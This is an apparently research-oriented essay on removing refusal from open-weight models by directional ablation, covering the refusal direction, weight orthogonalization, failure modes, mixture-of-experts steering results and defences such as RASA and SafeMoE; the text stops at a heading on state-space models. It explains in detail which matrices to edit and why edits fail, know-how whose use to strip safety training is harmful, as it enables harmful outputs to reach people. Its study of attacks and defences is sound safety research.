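# Removing refusal from open-weight models with non-standard architectures

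## How directional ablation works and what it assumes about a model

Directional ablation removes a behaviour from a neural network by deleting one direction from the vectors the network computes. Its best-known target is refusal, the trained habit of chat models to decline harmful requests. People who modify models call this use abliteration. It involves no further training. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) puts the requirements at a few hundred example prompts and a single graphics processor.

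It also requires the weights, the billions of trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. A company that serves a model only through its own website can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. Those measures don't apply to a copy on somebody else's machine, where the only safeguard left is whatever training put into the weights.

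Developers add refusal after the first and longest phase of training, which teaches a model to continue text but gives it no settled habit of declining requests. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) describes the usual next steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on curated pairs of requests and good answers, where the good answer to a harmful request is a refusal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then fits a second model to people's preferences between answers and trains the chat model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization is a simpler alternative that trains on the preference pairs themselves. Some models that reason at length before answering also undergo deliberative alignment, which teaches them to recall a written safety policy and reason about it. Some evidence suggests that such training leaves the underlying ability intact.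 Young's 2026 paper cites work in which preference optimization taught a model to bypass its capacity for toxic text without removing that capacity. If that holds generally, removing refusal makes the ability available again.

### The residual stream

Directional ablation depends on a particular feature of the transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of perhaps several thousand numbers for each token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a fixed entry in a lookup table. It then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block, also called the MLP, processes each token's vector on its own. Neither block replaces the vector. Each one reads it, computes an output, and adds that output on:

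x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

This running vector is the residual stream. Because the blocks only add to it, the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every block so far. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

Each attention or feed-forward block ends by multiplying an intermediate vector t by a matrix W, and the product Wt enters the residual stream. W is the output projection in an attention block and the down-projection in a feed-forward block. In a standard transformer, everything that enters the stream comes from these matrices, the embedding table, or constant bias terms.

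### Finding the direction and deleting it

In 2024 Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked whether refusal corresponds to a direction in this space. They ran a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the stream at the template tokens, the fixed markers that chat software inserts between the user's request and the model's answer. At these tokens the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer. For every combination of layer and template token, they subtracted the average activation on the harmless prompts from the average on the harmful ones to get a vector called the difference in means. They then used separate validation prompts to choose the vector that best met three criteria. Deleting it should stop refusals, adding it should cause them, and deleting it should hardly change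 the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. The chosen vector, scaled to length one, is the refusal direction r.

Deleting it from an activation x takes one line:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions and average (5, 4) on harmful prompts and (2, 0) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). If a prompt's activation x equals the harmful average, then r·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2. Subtracting 6.2r, which is (3.72, 4.96), from x leaves (1.28, −0.96). This has no component along r, since 0.6 × 1.28 − 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.

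A prompt at the harmless average, (2, 0), has r·x = 1.2, so subtracting (0.72, 0.96) again leaves (1.28, −0.96). The two averages always coincide after ablation because they differed only along r. When the method works, it works because later layers receive the same activation for the average harmful request as for the average harmless one. But ablation also removes the harmless prompt's component along r, which causes some of the method's side effects.

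### The 2024 result

Arditi and colleagues tested this on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They applied the formula at every layer and every token while each model ran. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the benchmark JailbreakBench. Deleting r lowered refusal rates and led to unsafe answers. Conversely, adding the difference-in-means vector at the layer it came from made the models refuse ordinary requests. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B refused on the ground that the information could be dangerous. This second result strengthens the causal claim, because deletion alone might reduce refusal only by breaking something it depends on.

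The effect varied with the model and the test conditions. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Arditi and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that a judge model marks as answered. It was 79% for Qwen 7B and 84% for Qwen 14B. For Llama-2 7B it was 23% with the default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 80% without it. The higher figure better describes the real exposure, since anyone who has the weights can drop the system prompt.

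The edit unsettled people because it was cheap and seemed to do little damage. Arditi and colleagues edited a 70-billion-parameter model for less than five dollars of computing. On standard tests of knowledge, science questions and arithmetic, most edited models scored within the margin of error of the originals, with Qwen 7B and Yi 34B the exceptions. Only scores on TruthfulQA, a test about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell consistently. Later measurements showed larger losses in some cases. In Young's 2025 comparison of four abliteration tools, the change in arithmetic scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8, and both extremes came from the same model, Yi-1.5-9B, under different tools. The technique therefore does minimal damage only with some pairings of tool and model.

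Arditi and colleagues called their paper an existence proof and said that their way of extracting the direction was probably not the best one. They also left open what the direction represents. It might stand for "refuse", "harm" or "danger", or for something with no simple name.

### From activations to weights

A model that needs r deleted at every step while it runs is awkward to share, so people circulate a copy with edited weights instead. Arditi and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent in a standard transformer.

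Take a block that is about to add its output Wt to the stream x, and ablate the result:

(x + Wt) − r(r·(x + Wt)) = [x − r(r·x)] + [Wt − r(r·Wt)]

The formula is linear, so it splits into a part for the old stream and a part for the new output. If every earlier contribution has already had its r component removed, then r·x = 0 and the first part is just x. The second part equals W′t, where W′ = W − r(rᵀW) is a new matrix that can be computed once and stored. Replacing W by W′ is called weight orthogonalization. If the embedding table is edited in the same way, r·x = 0 holds at the start, and the same argument then applies to each block in turn. A model with all its writing matrices edited therefore produces the same stream as the original model with r deleted at every step.

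Continuing the earlier example, suppose the stream is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r, and a block writes (2, 1). Ablating the sum, (2.8, 0.4), removes 2 units of r and leaves (1.6, −1.2). Editing the write first changes (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), and adding that to the stream also gives (1.6, −1.2).

The proof takes four lines of algebra, and each line relies on a property of the architecture that is easy to overlook because all ordinary transformers have it.

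Directional ablation first assumes that the model has a single residual stream. The argument for it requires r·x = 0 to hold for one vector x at every step. Hyper-connections use several parallel streams with learned mixing between them, so there is no single x to track.

The editor also has to know the output matrix of every writer, because one missed matrix can put r back. In a dense transformer the list is short. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many parallel feed-forward networks, and each of those networks has its own output matrix. Recurrent layers write through matrices that a program that searches for attention layers will not find. Even on ordinary models, common practice edits fewer matrices than the proof requires. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) describes the standard edit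 as a change to the attention output projection and the MLP down-projection, and the edits in Young's 2026 study also leave the embedding table unchanged. This omission is probably minor, because the embedding at a template token is identical for every prompt and so contributes nothing to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The embeddings of the words in the request do differ, though, and attention can read any component they have along r.

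The proof also assumes that nothing changes a block's output between the matrix and the stream. Ordinary transformers satisfy this because they rescale only the copy of the stream that a block reads, and the proof holds whatever a block does with its input. Some newer models also normalise the output, which can restore the removed direction. For example, if r is (0.6, 0.8), the edited write (0.8, −0.6) has no component along r. If normalisation doubles the second coordinate, the stream receives (0.8, −1.2), whose component along r is −0.48.

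The last assumption is empirical. Deleting r removes refusal only if refusal depends on a single direction and the difference in means finds that direction. The proof does not establish this, because it holds for any r, including a random one.

### Four ways to fail

When an abliterated model goes on refusing, it is tempting to conclude that its architecture resists the attack. The conclusion may be wrong, because four quite different things can produce the same disappointing number:

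1. The model has no such direction: refusal does not depend on any single direction that one could delete.
2. The direction is misread: it exists, but the estimate points somewhere else.
3. The edit is incomplete: the estimate is good, but some of r still reaches the stream.
4. The software cannot handle the model: the program crashes, or does not recognise the layers.

These obstacles to directional ablation differ in how long they are likely to last. A software gap lasts until somebody writes the missing code, and an incomplete edit can be fixed once somebody works out which matrices or operations it missed. A misread direction requires a better estimator. Only the absence of a direction would be a property of the model that defeats directional ablation entirely, and even that would not prevent other ways of changing the weights.

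Software failures are common and are almost no evidence of how safe a model is. Young's 2025 comparison covered four tools and 16 models. Heretic processed all 16, and the others processed 11, 9 and 5, although some of the gaps are pairings he did not test. The tool with the lowest count relied on an interpretability library that supported few of the models. Three of the four tools could not process Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which has no attention and carries information between tokens in a recurrent state. Heretic could, but someone with only the other three tools might have concluded that the model was robust.

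Incomplete edits are harder to notice because the program still finishes and reports success. In principle, checking for one is simple. If the edited model's stream still has a component along r, something is still writing it; if the component is gone and the model still refuses, the problem is with r. Tools also often leave edits incomplete on purpose, varying the strength of the subtraction from layer to layer or skipping layers to preserve the model's other abilities. Young notes that later layers can partly compensate for a component that an edit has removed. They may do this by writing r again after a partial edit, but after a complete edit they can only compensate through other directions.

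*Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) gives the clearest account of misreading. At least in the last layer, activations cluster far from zero along a direction that all prompts share, and the difference in means often overlaps with that direction. In the example above, the harmless average (2, 0) lies along the first axis, and r = (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6 with that axis, so part of what the formula deletes has nothing to do with refusal. Dang and Ngo remove the shared part from r before ablation. In the example, r becomes (0, 1), and ablation then leaves the harmless average unchanged and moves the harmful one from (5, 4) to (5, 0).

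Dang and Ngo tested eight models. After standard ablation, Llama-3.2-3B still opened 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, and the correction raised its attack success rate from 10% to 57%. Gemma-2-9B collapsed into repeated words on half of its prompts, and the correction reduced that to 1%. Dang and Ngo edited only the stream after the last layer, where they could calculate the effect on the output exactly, so these percentages do not carry over to edits of the whole network. Still, a better estimate of the same direction fixed much of what had looked like resistance to ablation in one ordinary dense model and fragility in another.

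The choice of prompts can also spoil the estimate. The usual harmless prompts are everyday instructions, which differ from the harmful prompts in topic as well as in harm. But in one attempt to match the topics, summarized by Young, the matched prompts yielded no working refusal direction. Two defences interfere with estimating the direction, and neither needs an unusual architecture. *INSEP* (2026) proposes one that collapses the estimate on which weight-editing attacks rely. Young cites another that plants decoy directions and cut one attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 88.7% to 18%.

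### One direction or several

A harder question is whether a model might have no refusal direction to delete, which has become a dispute over how many directions refusal has.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They optimized each direction so that deleting it made the model answer harmful requests but left harmless answers unchanged, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. They found cones of directions, each built from up to five perpendicular vectors, in which any mixture of the vectors with non-negative weights also controls refusal. The weakest mixtures became less effective as the cones grew. Deleting one direction also weakened another, perpendicular one in later layers, because the blocks in between mix them. Several directions still passed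 a stricter test of independence, in which deleting either of two directions must leave the other's presence in the stream unchanged at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting four or more of these directions together worked better than deleting the ordinary difference-in-means direction.

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, reached a similar practical conclusion with a different method. They spread a small grid of prototype points over the activations from harmful prompts, then subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from each point to get several closely related directions. With only one prototype, this is the same as taking the difference in means. Using several directions suppressed refusal better than using one.

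Later results point the other way. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) measured how much control each additional direction adds in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough to switch refusal on and off, further ones added little, and several different directions worked about equally well. Even five directions did not capture refusal in general contexts, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline every request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and found them clearly distinct. Adding any one of them had nearly the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Deleting directions had less uniform effects. When the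 safety direction was removed, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in categories such as incomplete questions or tasks beyond their abilities.

These findings conflict less than the titles suggest, because "how many directions does refusal have" can mean either how many directions each control refusal or how many someone has to delete to remove it. Many directions seem to control refusal. But if every direction in a cone does, deleting one good one may be enough, in which case a five-dimensional cone gives no more protection than a single line. The number someone has to delete is what matters for a safeguard, and for safety refusals in ordinary chat models it looks close to one, with some gain from deleting a few more. Nobody in this debate has shown a safety-trained chat model in which no direction matters.

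A model may represent the harmfulness of a request separately from its refusal to help. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it. The work also showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it. A direction computed from a difference in means may blend the two signals.

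In reasoning models, the decision to refuse may not yet be made at the template tokens. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four such models on prompts where refusal depends on the written reasoning. One model's decision was usually fixed within its first few sentences, while GPT-OSS-20B's formed more gradually. Ablation made all four more compliant with harmful requests, but less reliably than in chat models that answer at once, and it typically lowered their scores on reasoning tests by 5 to 30%. GPT-OSS-20B is also a mixture-of-experts model, so if ablation works poorly on it, the routing, the long reasoning and the safety training are all possible causes.

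Some tools no longer estimate directions. Young describes Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, now the default method in Heretic. For each targeted matrix, it records the outputs on harmless and harmful prompts, then searches for a small change to the matrix that preserves the outputs on harmless prompts and moves the outputs on harmful prompts towards them. This can work whether refusal is a line, a cone or something with no simple shape, as long as the matrix's output carries it and a small change can reach it. A model without a refusal direction would therefore still be vulnerable. The method needs more computation and risks fitting the particular prompts too closely, and its user still has to know which matrices write to the residual stream.

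## Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few of its many feed-forward networks, called experts, on each token. It therefore needs less computation than a dense model of the same size, which uses all its layers' parameters on every token. OLMoE, a small open model, has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only about 1.3 billion for each token. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) reports that most recent open-weight language models use this design. Some, such as Qwen3-Next, combine it with recurrent layers. If routed experts interfered with directional ablation, refusal would be harder to remove from a large share of current models.

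### How the router works

Each mixture-of-experts layer has a router, usually a single matrix Ψ. Multiplying the token's vector x by Ψ gives one score per expert, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

p = softmax(Ψx)

The layer then runs the k experts with the largest weights, a step known as top-k selection, and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight:

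y = Σ p_e · FFN_e(x), summed over the k selected experts e

The sum y enters the residual stream at the point where a dense model would add the output of its one feed-forward network.

Suppose a layer has four experts and the router gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the layer runs only the first two experts and outputs 0.64 times the first result plus 0.24 times the second. Many models rescale the selected weights to add up to one, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27. Other models don't rescale, so a layer adds less to the residual stream when its router spreads the weight across many experts. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router selects and add their output to the same sum.

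The router selects experts separately for each token in each mixture-of-experts layer, so a 100-token prompt requires 2,400 selections in a model with 24 of these layers.

### Many writers, one stream

Mixture-of-experts models have many more matrices to edit than dense models of the same depth. A dense model with 24 layers has 48 matrices that write to the residual stream, one for attention and one for the feed-forward network in each layer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B also has 24 layers, but each has 32 experts, so it has 24 such matrices for attention and 768 for experts.

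The algebra hardly changes, though. Each expert ends with its own down-projection W_e, so the layer writes Σ p_e W_e t_e, where t_e is the expert's intermediate vector. Removing the component along r gives

y − r(r·y) = Σ p_e (W_e − r(rᵀW_e)) t_e

The routing weights are scalars, so they commute with the projection. Projecting the same refusal direction r out of every expert's matrix therefore removes r from the layer's output, whichever experts the router picks.

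If r is again (0.6, 0.8), and one expert writes (2, 1) with weight 0.7 while another writes (1, 3) with weight 0.3, the layer outputs (1.7, 1.6). The component of this output along r is 2.3, and removing it leaves (0.32, −0.24). Editing the experts separately gives the same result, because their outputs become (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the weighted sum of these is (0.32, −0.24). If the editor overlooks the second expert, a component of 0.9 along r remains in the output, but only on tokens routed to that expert. The model would then appear to refuse erratically. A tool written for dense models may also fail to find the expert matrices at all.

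Deleting r can also change the routing, because the router takes the residual stream as input. Some tokens may therefore go to different experts than before, a side effect that dense models cannot have. Ablating activations is still equivalent to editing weights.

A complete edit is therefore possible, but whether it removes refusal has to be tested. Refusal might depend on a direction in the residual stream to which many components contribute, as in dense models. It might instead come from a few specialised experts, or from the routing, if the model refuses because harmful requests reach different experts from harmless ones. Even specialised experts would have to write refusal to the shared residual stream, where ablation can delete it. Ablation would be much harder if different experts wrote refusal along different directions, so that no single direction r covered them all.

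### Steering the stream and steering from one expert

The most direct evidence comes from *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026), which studies GPT-OSS 20B, OLMoE and Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral has eight large experts in each of its 32 layers, and two of them run for each token. OLMoE is at the other extreme, with 64 small experts in each of its 16 layers and eight running for each token.

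Marbut and colleagues computed difference-in-means vectors from the stream, as Arditi and colleagues had done. Their method, activation steering, subtracts the whole difference vector from every token at one layer, whereas ablation removes only each activation's component along r. In the two-dimensional example used earlier for ablation, the vector is (3, 4), so steering moves the harmful average from (5, 4) to (2, 0), where the harmless average was. But it also moves the harmless average from (2, 0) to (−1, −4). Steering is cruder than ablation in this respect, but it still tests whether a single direction in the stream controls refusal.

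They tested each model on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench with no system prompt, with a two-sentence prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests, and with a longer safety prompt from Llama 2. GPT-4o judged whether each output was a refusal, a full response or a non-response (gibberish, or text that neither refuses nor helps). Only full responses counted as successful attacks. On a sample of 750 outputs, human raters agreed with GPT-4o about 85% of the time on whether an output was a full response, so gaps of a few points between methods mean little. Many of the disagreements concerned outputs cut short by the token limit.

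The table gives the attack success rates. The last column is calculated from the percentages that Marbut and colleagues report.

| Model | System prompt | No steering | Whole stream | One expert, free location | One expert, fixed location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | none | 10% | 94% | 73% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | short | 0% | 66% | 74% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | long | 0% | 83% | 28% | 13% |
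| Mixtral 8x7B | none | 46% | 92% | 88% | 45% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | short | 8% | 77% | 21% | 7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | long | 6% | 77% | 72% | 1% |
| OLMoE | none | 64% | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| OLMoE | short | 35% | 94% | 79% | 94% |
| OLMoE | long | 52% | 93% | 75% | 88% |

Steering the whole residual stream raised attack success to roughly 65 to 95% in every setting, about as high as such methods reach on dense models. It required no knowledge of the experts. A single vector can counteract their combined contributions, whatever each expert does individually.

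Marbut and colleagues ran GPT-OSS 20B with its weights compressed to four bits and used a chat format that made it answer without reasoning first. They chose this format because their method selects a vector based on the first words of the response, which in a reasoning model are not yet a refusal or an acceptance. The 94% was therefore measured without the stage in which the model normally considers its safety policy.

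The last two columns of the table come from a second experiment, which measured how much of the effect a single expert could reproduce. The router selects some experts too rarely to provide enough recorded outputs to average, so Marbut and colleagues forced each expert in turn to process every token and computed a difference in means from its outputs alone. They then scaled that expert's vector by the weight the router gave the expert and subtracted it from the layer's output.

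The free version allowed any expert in the model that the router chose noticeably more or less often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and it recovered 78% of the attack success of whole-stream steering on average. The fixed version required the layer and token position that had worked best for the whole stream, and the average fell to 54%. Using the vectors of all the selected experts in a layer together gave similar figures, 78% with a free choice of location and 61% with the fixed one.

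These averages slightly overstate the effect of steering a single expert, because Marbut and colleagues divide the single-expert attack success rate by the whole-stream rate without first subtracting the requests that the model answers unsteered. Mixtral with no system prompt answered 46 of the 100 requests unsteered and 92 under whole-stream steering, so an intervention that did nothing would have recovered 50%. The fixed single-expert version recovered 49%, and it did not raise Mixtral's attack success in any of the three settings. Subtracting the baselines lowers the 78% to about 73% and the 54% to about 45%, and most of that 45% comes from OLMoE. OLMoE also has the weakest safety training of the three models, as its unsteered figures show.

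The single-expert results also look different when measured by refusals instead of answers. With the fixed single-expert vector, GPT-OSS refused only 3% of requests across the three prompt settings, but 59% of its outputs were non-responses. Mixtral's refusals fell from 80% to 48%, while its full responses stayed at about 20%. Marbut and colleagues found that non-responses often contained stray reasoning about the request, including how the model might answer it without breaking its rules. Evidently, a vector from one expert can stop a model from refusing without making it answer.

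The location matters because the residual stream accumulates the output of every block so far, whereas an expert's output contains only what that expert adds. The layer where the accumulated refusal signal is easiest to steer may therefore not be one where any expert contributes much of it. Marbut and colleagues attribute the shortfall at the fixed location to refusal signal that bypasses that layer's experts.

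The 78% figure is evidence that the outputs of individual experts contain refusal signal, but it does not measure how much of the model's refusal one expert is responsible for. All the experts in a layer receive the same residual stream as input. If that stream already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, almost any expert's output will differ between them too, and so will yield a usable vector. The intervention also acts on every token, including those the router never sends to the expert in question. Testing whether the model needs a particular expert in order to refuse would require removing that expert.

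At the fixed location, expert-level steering recovered 76% of the full effect without a system prompt and 46% with one. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the experts hold the refusals learned in training, while attention carries refusals based on instructions in a system prompt. This fits other researchers' findings about the two kinds of block, but Marbut and colleagues did not isolate the attention blocks to test it.

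### Whether there are safety experts

A different line of research locates refusal in a small set of experts. In *SAFEx* (2025), switching off 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 in each of its 48 layers, lowered its refusal rate by 22%. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) build on such findings in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*. They argue that the router of a safety-trained model sends harmful requests to safety-critical experts, and that the model's safety depends heavily on this routing. They fine-tuned three models and found that the further the routing of harmful requests drifted from its original pattern, the more harmful the answers became, even when the training data was harmless.

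If this account is right, routing statistics should identify the experts that matter for refusal. To test this, Marbut and colleagues counted how often each expert was the router's first choice over the last five tokens, for 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and took the difference between the two sets. In GPT-OSS and OLMoE, most experts were chosen equally often for both sets and a few were chosen much more often for one, as one would expect of safety experts.

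But the difference was a poor predictor of which experts gave effective steering vectors. Its correlation with a vector's effect on refusal ranged from −0.35 to 0.32 across the nine combinations of model and system prompt. Marbut and colleagues also compared vectors from the supposed safety experts, those with the largest differences, with vectors from randomly chosen other experts, after the same preliminary screening. In GPT-OSS, the supposed safety experts did better in all three settings, with average attack success of 32% against 12% when there was no system prompt. In OLMoE, the two groups were about equal. In Mixtral, they were about equal without a system prompt, but the random experts did better with a system prompt.

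Counting only the router's first choice of expert exaggerates how specialised the routing is. In GPT-OSS, the four selected experts together hold only 15% of the router's total weight on average, when an even split over 32 experts would give any four of them 12.5%. The first choice gets just 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so all four contribute almost equally to the output. When Marbut and colleagues counted all four, much of the apparent concentration disappeared. Mixtral showed little concentration to begin with, perhaps because it has only eight experts per layer and each has to handle many kinds of input.

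Another possibility is that the counts reflect something other than refusal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *RASET* that routing mostly follows the topic of a request. They tried to vary refusal, topic and harmful intent separately, and compared the experts that received the most routing weight in each condition.

The paper's best-controlled test gave each model the same harmful prompt with two continuations, a refusal and a compliant answer. On average, the two continuations shared 7.9 of the eight most heavily used experts in each layer in GPT-OSS, 7.8 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 7.2 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The overlap was lower when the models refused two different harmful prompts, at 5.3, 5.8 and 6.7 respectively.

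In a second test, Zhang and colleagues put an instruction to refuse in front of ordinary coding and translation tasks. The overlap between each task with and without the instruction was 7.0 for coding and 7.7 for translation. The overlap between the coding and translation tasks, both with the instruction, was only 2.9.

The third test is the most relevant to safety experts, but its result is less clear-cut. Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar subject and sentence structure, such as changing a request to hack a government database into one to protect it. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between routing patterns, which is zero when the patterns are identical. It was 0.10 between a harmful request and its harmless rewrite, compared with about 0.23 between random pairs of requests. Changing only the intent therefore shifted the routing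 much less than changing the subject, but more than adding the instruction to refuse, which had shifted it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The test is small, with seven pairs listed, and some of the rewrites change the subject as well as the intent.

On this evidence, topic explains most of the routing, and harmful intent may explain some of the rest. Harmful test prompts have characteristic topics, such as weapons, drugs and fraud, so the router will select an expert that specialises in chemistry more often for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, whether or not that expert contributes to refusal. The difference in means has the same weakness, but researchers test each candidate vector before using it, and a routing count alone does not include such a test.

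*SAFEx* still shows that switching off experts reduces refusals, but an expert can be necessary for refusing without being specialised in it. If an expert helps the model understand a request about explosives, switching it off will impair both refusals and useful answers. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern when they reran two methods that interfere with the choice of experts. Across five models, average scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70% to 59% with one method and to 45% with the other.

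Potraghloo and colleagues found a related effect while studying how to make these models faster. Operators can do this by running fewer experts than the model was trained to use, dropping those with the lowest routing weights. The researchers kept about two thirds of the selected experts in nine models and sent harmful requests wrapped in a prompt that discourages refusal. The share of requests answered rose significantly in three models: by 18.4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. MMLU scores for these three models fell by less than two points. GPT-OSS 20B showed no significant change, and Qwen3-30B-A3B became somewhat safer.

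In these three models, dropping the experts with the lowest router weights weakened refusal, which suggests that refusal depended on the combined output of many experts rather than on a few that the router weights heavily for harmful requests. None of the three models rescales the selected weights, so dropping experts also shrinks the layer's entire contribution to the residual stream. This may partly explain the result, although two other models without rescaling showed no significant increase. Nearly all of the effect arose while the model processed the prompt and produced its first token. Running the full set of experts up to that point left at most 0.9 percentage points of the increase.

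### GPT-OSS 20B with its reasoning left on

Marbut and colleagues steered GPT-OSS 20B's activations at runtime and skipped its reasoning stage. Yamaguchi and colleagues left reasoning on and used directional ablation. They computed one direction from the residual stream and applied that same direction separately to each expert's weight matrices, as the algebra above requires.

The unedited model refused 93.4% of 487 test prompts, which included clearly harmful and borderline requests. After ablation, it still refused 7.0% with a direction computed at the end of the prompt and 3.5% with a direction averaged over the written reasoning. Ablating a single shared direction therefore removed most refusals in a model with 768 experts, even though it was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules.

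The edited model was less capable of giving harmful answers than those percentages suggest. On 24 prompts that all four models in the study had always refused, Yamaguchi and colleagues scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing response. GPT-OSS 20B averaged 0.56 with the first direction and 0.52 with the second. With the first direction, 40% of its outputs on these prompts never reached an answer, compared with 2% before the edit, and some looped endlessly or became gibberish. Almost all the outputs that finished scored high. With the second direction, only 4% were incomplete, so its middling average must come mostly from refusals and weak answers.

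Long reasoning seems more likely than expert routing to explain this patchy result. In the same study, Qwen3-8B, a dense reasoning model with no experts, averaged 0.60 and 0.50 on the same 24 prompts after ablation, almost the same as GPT-OSS 20B. The experiment by Marbut and colleagues also suggests that reasoning is the main obstacle, since GPT-OSS 20B complied readily when it could not reason first. However, the two studies differ in their method, their judge and the precision of the weights, so this isn't a clean comparison.

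### Safety training that takes routing into account

Developers could try to make the expert layers more robust. Ordinary safety training may not do this, because it only rewards the model for refusing. The model can learn to send harmful requests to experts that already refuse, leaving the experts that would have answered unchanged. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an alignment shortcut.

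To test for this, Liang and colleagues gave OLMoE ordinary safety training against three kinds of jailbreak (prompts reworded to get around refusal). The share of harmless responses rose from between 10 and 47% to between 99 and 100%. When they ran the trained model on the prompts with its original routing, the share fell to between 54 and 61%. Much of the improvement therefore came from changes in routing, but some came from changes in the experts, since the share was still higher than before training.

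Their alternative, RASA, alternates between two training steps. It first finds the experts that are more active when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model refuses the plain version of the same request, and trains only those experts to refuse while the router is frozen. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to treat the jailbreak like the plain request. With the original routing restored, a model trained this way still gave harmless responses 94 to 96% of the time. Restoring the old weights of the retrained experts, about 10 to 15% of each layer, cut the rate of harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of other experts left it at 92%.

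*SAFEx* and Liang and colleagues use the idea of safety experts differently. *SAFEx* applies it to experts that help the model refuse, while Liang and colleagues apply it to experts that are active when refusal fails. The studies also disagree about which layers matter. In OLMoE, Liang and colleagues found their experts almost entirely in the first few layers, while Kim and colleagues found that routing drifted most in the upper ones. An experiment that trains certain experts to refuse and then undoes the training shows that those experts can hold refusal, but the original model may have kept it somewhere else.

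RASA defends well against hostile prompts, but it has limits. Liang and colleagues built an attack that used full knowledge of the model to find prompts that avoid the retrained experts. It succeeded 85% of the time on the original model, 60% after ordinary safety training and 12% after RASA. Attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation still succeeded roughly half the time against an extended version of the method. Training against all three kinds of jailbreak also raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive questions from 5% to 24%.

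In all these tests the attacker could change only the prompt. Someone with the weights can also change the model, which RASA is not designed to prevent. The retrained experts still write their refusals to the single residual stream. If those refusals share a direction there, as they seem to in other models, ablation should still remove them, though Liang and colleagues did not test this.

Kim and colleagues propose SafeMoE, a defence that penalises a model during fine-tuning whenever its routing of harmful requests departs from the original pattern. Fine-tuning on purely harmful examples raised GPT-OSS 20B's share of unsafe answers from 2% to 84% without the penalty, but only to 7% with it. When OLMoE was fine-tuned on data that included some harmful examples, the share was 62% without the penalty and 5% with it. The penalty added about 2% to training time. SafeMoE is useful to a company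 that fine-tunes models on customers' data, because the company runs the training and can insist on the penalty, but a person who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

An attack can still remove refusal when the penalty preserves the routing. Zhang and colleagues tested SafeMoE against an attack that retrains a few experts and leaves the router unchanged. Average attack success over three models, counting only coherent and specific answers, fell from 61% to 46%. The harmful requests still went to their usual experts, but those experts no longer produced refusals. This result is difficult to reconcile with the view that safety depends mainly on the routing.

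*SEAL* (2026) describes a third approach, which puts extra safety training into the shared experts. Since these run on every token, an attacker cannot avoid them by manipulating the router. This protects against attacks on routing, but directional ablation doesn't need to change the router. Weight orthogonalization can be applied to a shared expert's output matrix as it can to any other. Concentrating safety in the shared experts may even make it easier to find. *SEAL* cites pruning attacks in which disabling 1 to 5% of a model's neurons was enough to collapse its safety training, and shared experts mattered far more than their size would suggest.

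## State-space, recurrent, convolutional and hybrid models

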